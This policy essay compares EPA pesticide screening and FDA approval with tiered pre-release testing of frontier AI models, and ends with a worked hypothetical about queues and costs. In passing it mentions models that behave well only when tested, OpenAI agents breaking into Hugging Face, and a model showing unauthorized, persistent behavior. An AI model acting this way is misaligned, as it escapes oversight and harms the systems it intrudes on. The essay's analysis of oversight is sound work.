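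*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, argues that it is an advantage that these models take less time to develop than drugs. Drug trials take years, partly because each phase needs approval and depends on earlier results. Training a model usually takes months, so regulators could do much of their work during training.

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, but many more people can modify them by training them further or connecting them to other software. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to decide what counts as a new product. It also makes evidence harder to combine, because users of an AI model may be running versions that behave differently, whereas thousands of patients can take the same molecule. Companies that modify a model may also know too little about the original to test it properly. An institute could finish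 testing every major release in its queue while hundreds of untested versions remained in use.

AI tests also go out of date faster than the EPA's. A laboratory can run the 2009 pubertal assay on a new pesticide today, and the result means the same as it did then. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that AI researchers build fixed tests expecting them to become much less useful within months. The UK's hardest cyber range had already lost much of its value for comparing the best models when its first results were published.

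As automated tests become too easy for models, people do more of the testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that human uplift studies, in which people attempt a difficult task with and without a model's help, can provide harder tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that automated tests cover many topics and are easy to repeat, but poorly imitate the back-and-forth of real misuse. A screen that every leading model sets off only adds a step before the in-depth tests, because it no longer helps testers choose which models to examine.

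A chemical acts the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but training might teach an AI model to behave well in tests and differently in real use. A model's passing result therefore needs more checking than a negative hormone assay does.

Like AI developers, drug and pesticide companies run their own tests. In an episode of Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Daniel Carpenter called it a myth that the FDA performs clinical trials. But the FDA tightly specifies many drug tests, judges the results and can refuse approval, whereas AI developers often choose the tests and decide what the results mean themselves.

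Outsiders are starting to take on some of this work. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would also test models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Neither arrangement is equivalent to an FDA veto, because the government tests are voluntary and developers could have a lot of influence over a body they set up themselves.

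### Match in-depth testing to the expected number of flags

The endocrine program stalled between Tier 1 screening and Tier 2 testing, so a faster screen would only have lengthened the queue for Tier 2. Faster screening in AI assessment will likewise lengthen the queue for in-depth tests unless testers can also complete more of those tests.

In-depth AI work can also take much longer than planned. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reviewed the behavior of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. The material included roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage fees. If every review took three times as long as planned, a team that expected to finish 18 a year would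 finish six.

Timo Minssen, a law professor interviewed in the same podcast as Carpenter, said strict requirements for medical devices can be justified if authorities have the capacity and funding to enforce them. The US government's AI testers may lack these resources. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) describes their division as tiny and without a permanent leader.

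The EPA's record is also the best argument against putting capacity first, because more reviewers would not have helped while the program's leaders would neither order the wildlife tests nor cancel them.

A tiered program needs enough capacity to keep up, but having that capacity does not guarantee that anyone will use it. AI testers also need more spare capacity than they would if models escalated to in-depth tests at a steady average rate. If several developers reach the same dangerous ability within a few weeks, all their models will need those tests at once.

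### Fix the escalation criteria before results arrive

After the Tier 1 results came in, the EPA's leaders set aside the agreed criteria for the 17 pesticides flagged for wildlife tests. OpenAI already suspected that Astra was at the Critical level while it was still promising to update its policy for such models.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting thresholds in advance and separating early warning signs from confirmed findings. In their study at Amazon, the researchers tested whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with four types of weapon more than public sources do. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions for all four, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in people's plans for only one. Without a threshold set in advance, a company could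 have chosen whichever result suited it.

But people can only write criteria for dangers they have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with bank stress tests, which before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. The experts Microsoft consulted on genome editing and nanoscience also found it hard to set risk thresholds before knowing how people would use a technology. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorized behavior that came with greater persistence, a problem that a list of dangerous abilities might not have covered.

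The rule works better if it is stricter about clearing models than about flagging them. Testers should be free to escalate a model for a reason they did not foresee. But before they use a new standard to clear a flagged model, they should publish the standard and apply it to every model in the batch, including those that passed. This requirement would have prevented the EPA's one-sided second look at 17 pesticides. It would also send more models to in-depth testing, so the rule is practical only if testers have spare capacity.

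### Give each stage a deadline and a consequence

Congress set no date for finishing the hormone tests, and the EPA missed the dates in its 2001 settlement by years, with few consequences. The FDA has a similar problem with studies that companies promise to do after a drug is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments and submitted another eight for review, which left 60 percent outstanding. Companies have much less reason to hurry with these studies than with the ones they must finish before they can sell the drug.

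Fines may not provide that reason, because large technology companies often treat them as a routine item in their annual budgets, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

Timing matters even more for AI because a late result may be useless. Anthropic uses a small version of tiered testing on its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. A model scores each environment for incentives to seek power, and people review the highest-scoring ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that this process did not catch every problematic environment before models trained on it.

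Deadlines can also do harm. Testers in a hurry may miss a danger, and if a model goes on sale automatically when time runs out, its developer benefits from answering questions slowly. By contrast, a new industrial chemical stays off the US market when the EPA is late, so the agency's delay may hold up a company that did everything on time.

Even a short review deadline can be long relative to an AI model's time in use. *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA may take up to 30 days to review the plan for each phase of a drug trial. Three consecutive 30-day reviews would take up a third of a model's time in use if its developer replaced it after nine months.

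This lesson holds if the consequence of a delay never benefits whoever caused it. When a developer is late with data, restrictions on its model should stay in place. When the testers are late, the developer should be able to release the model with temporary safeguards, and the testers should have to publish the reasons for the delay and a new date.

### Skip the screen when existing evidence is enough

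Under its 2023 plan, the EPA skips the Tier 1 battery for pesticides that already have an adequate rat reproduction study. OpenAI's policy similarly lets the company apply safeguards without an in-depth test. The company applied stricter security to Astra 25 days before it confirmed the model's abilities.

Skipping an AI screen, however, saves much less money than skipping the Tier 1 battery, which costs about $858,000 per chemical. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad set of automated tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models. The open models also needed 20,000 hours on specialized chips, and two companies let the researchers use their models for free. Even so, the screen was far cheaper per model than the $400,000 analysis of the Hugging Face incident.

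The more serious objection is that old evidence may not apply to a new model. A pesticide tested on rats in 2005 is the same chemical today, but an AI model can change from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra passed its alignment tests, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standard the same month. Further training can also remove a model's safeguards or give it new abilities.

Existing evidence is therefore a better reason to assume that a model is dangerous than to clear it. If the previous version could break into well-defended systems, the developer can reasonably apply the same safeguards to the next one without waiting for a screen. The developer should still run the screen, which takes few resources and might reveal something new. A new in-depth test may be unnecessary if its result would not change the safeguards. The EPA uses the same reasoning to close some pesticide cases when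 the existing exposure limit is strict enough.

### Publish how many items are waiting

For years, outsiders had trouble seeing how little the endocrine program was doing, partly because the number of test orders made its progress look greater than it was. The public table that the EPA set up after the 2024 settlement now shows which companies have responded to the agency's demands for data and which chemicals still have no decision.

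US government testing of AI has become less open. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. ABC News reported in November that the testing division had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Independent figures on the queue would therefore be especially useful.

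Developers could fairly object that these figures reveal trade secrets. If only a few companies submit models, even a count of one may show that a particular company has an unreleased model with dangerous abilities. But chemical regulation shows how broadly companies can use an exception for trade secrets. Creager's *To Test or Not to Test* describes how the EPA was supposed to publish health data on industrial chemicals under a 1976 law, but companies routinely blocked publication by invoking the agency's duty to protect confidential business information.

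Testers could publish totals every three months and name the models only after release. The totals should include how many models entered and left each stage and the longest current wait. If testers published only the size of the backlog, they could easily improve it by flagging fewer models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators check how many of a company's internal alerts its filters discard before a person sees them, and how quickly reviewers handle the rest. The same checks would work for a queue of models.

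Publication alone does little to force action. In July 2026, the EPA still stated on its website that it "plans to require" the tests it had recommended 11 years earlier. But counting takes little effort, and without the counts, outsiders can't tell whether the testers are meeting their deadlines.

### A hypothetical institute

Suppose an institute screens 40 models a year, flags 35 percent of them and can complete six in-depth assessments. The numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. The US government's testers had completed just over 40 assessments in total by May 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware).

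The institute flags 14 models a year and assesses six of them, leaving eight unassessed. It could truthfully announce that it had reached a final decision on 32 of 40 models, or 80 percent, even though the screen had flagged all eight of the others.

To keep up, the institute would need 2⅓ times its present capacity. If each extra assessment cost $400,000 in model fees, as the review of the Hugging Face incident did, the eight extra assessments would cost $3.2 million a year, plus staff. Even then the institute would have no spare capacity for years with more flags than average. If each model independently has a 35 percent chance of being flagged, it would flag 17 or more in about one year in five. The institute could also close the gap by raising its threshold until the screen flagged only 15 percent of models, but this would not make any model safer.

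If no model left the market, the backlog would reach 40 after five years. Suppose instead that developers replace each model nine months after the institute flags it. If the institute takes models in order of arrival, the backlog grows for about 16 months and then levels off at 10 or 11. From then on, every flagged model waits nine months. Each year the institute assesses six models just as their developers are about to replace them, and the other eight are replaced without being assessed.

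Testing the newest model first would be better. The institute could then start testing six models a year soon after flagging them. The other eight would still drop out of the queue after nine months, but on average only six models would be waiting. Ranking models by expected harm would be better still, if the screen gives enough information. The order matters less for pesticides, because a study of a pesticide flagged in 2015 can still be useful in 2026.

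The institute also needs a rule for models that are waiting. The table compares three rules for one flagged model. It assumes a 30 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous, unrestricted release causes $100 million of expected harm a month. A delay costs the developer and its customers $50 million a month. Provisional safeguards, such as monitoring the model and limits on who can use it, cost $5 million a month and prevent 80 percent of the harm.

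| Rule while the model waits | Cost to the public per month | Cost to the developer and its customers per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $30 million | None | $30 million |
| Delay | None | $50 million | $50 million |
| Provisional safeguards | $6 million | $5 million | $11 million |

Provisional safeguards are cheapest here. Delay would be cheapest if a dangerous model caused more than $750 million of harm a month, and simple release would be cheapest if it caused less than about $21 million a month.

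The rules also create different incentives. Under the release rule, a developer, much like the maker of an older pesticide, has no reason to help the institute finish. The delay rule gives the developer a strong reason to press for a decision, but the institute can assess only six of the 14 flagged models a year. Developers would probably withdraw or replace the other eight before they could go on sale, so the institute's lack of staff would in effect ban more than half of the flagged models, whether or not they were dangerous.

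Provisional safeguards let a developer earn money while it waits for a decision, and it still gains from a favorable one as long as the restrictions are a real inconvenience. US law already lets the EPA do something similar for new industrial chemicals, which companies may sell under restrictions while they produce more data. An institute could also set a cap on the number of users until it finished its assessment, similar to the limits on test marketing that *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes.

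These safeguards work only while the developer controls access. Once it publishes a model's weights, other people can remove the restrictions, and the developer can't recall the copies. For open-weight models, the institute would have to choose between release and delay.
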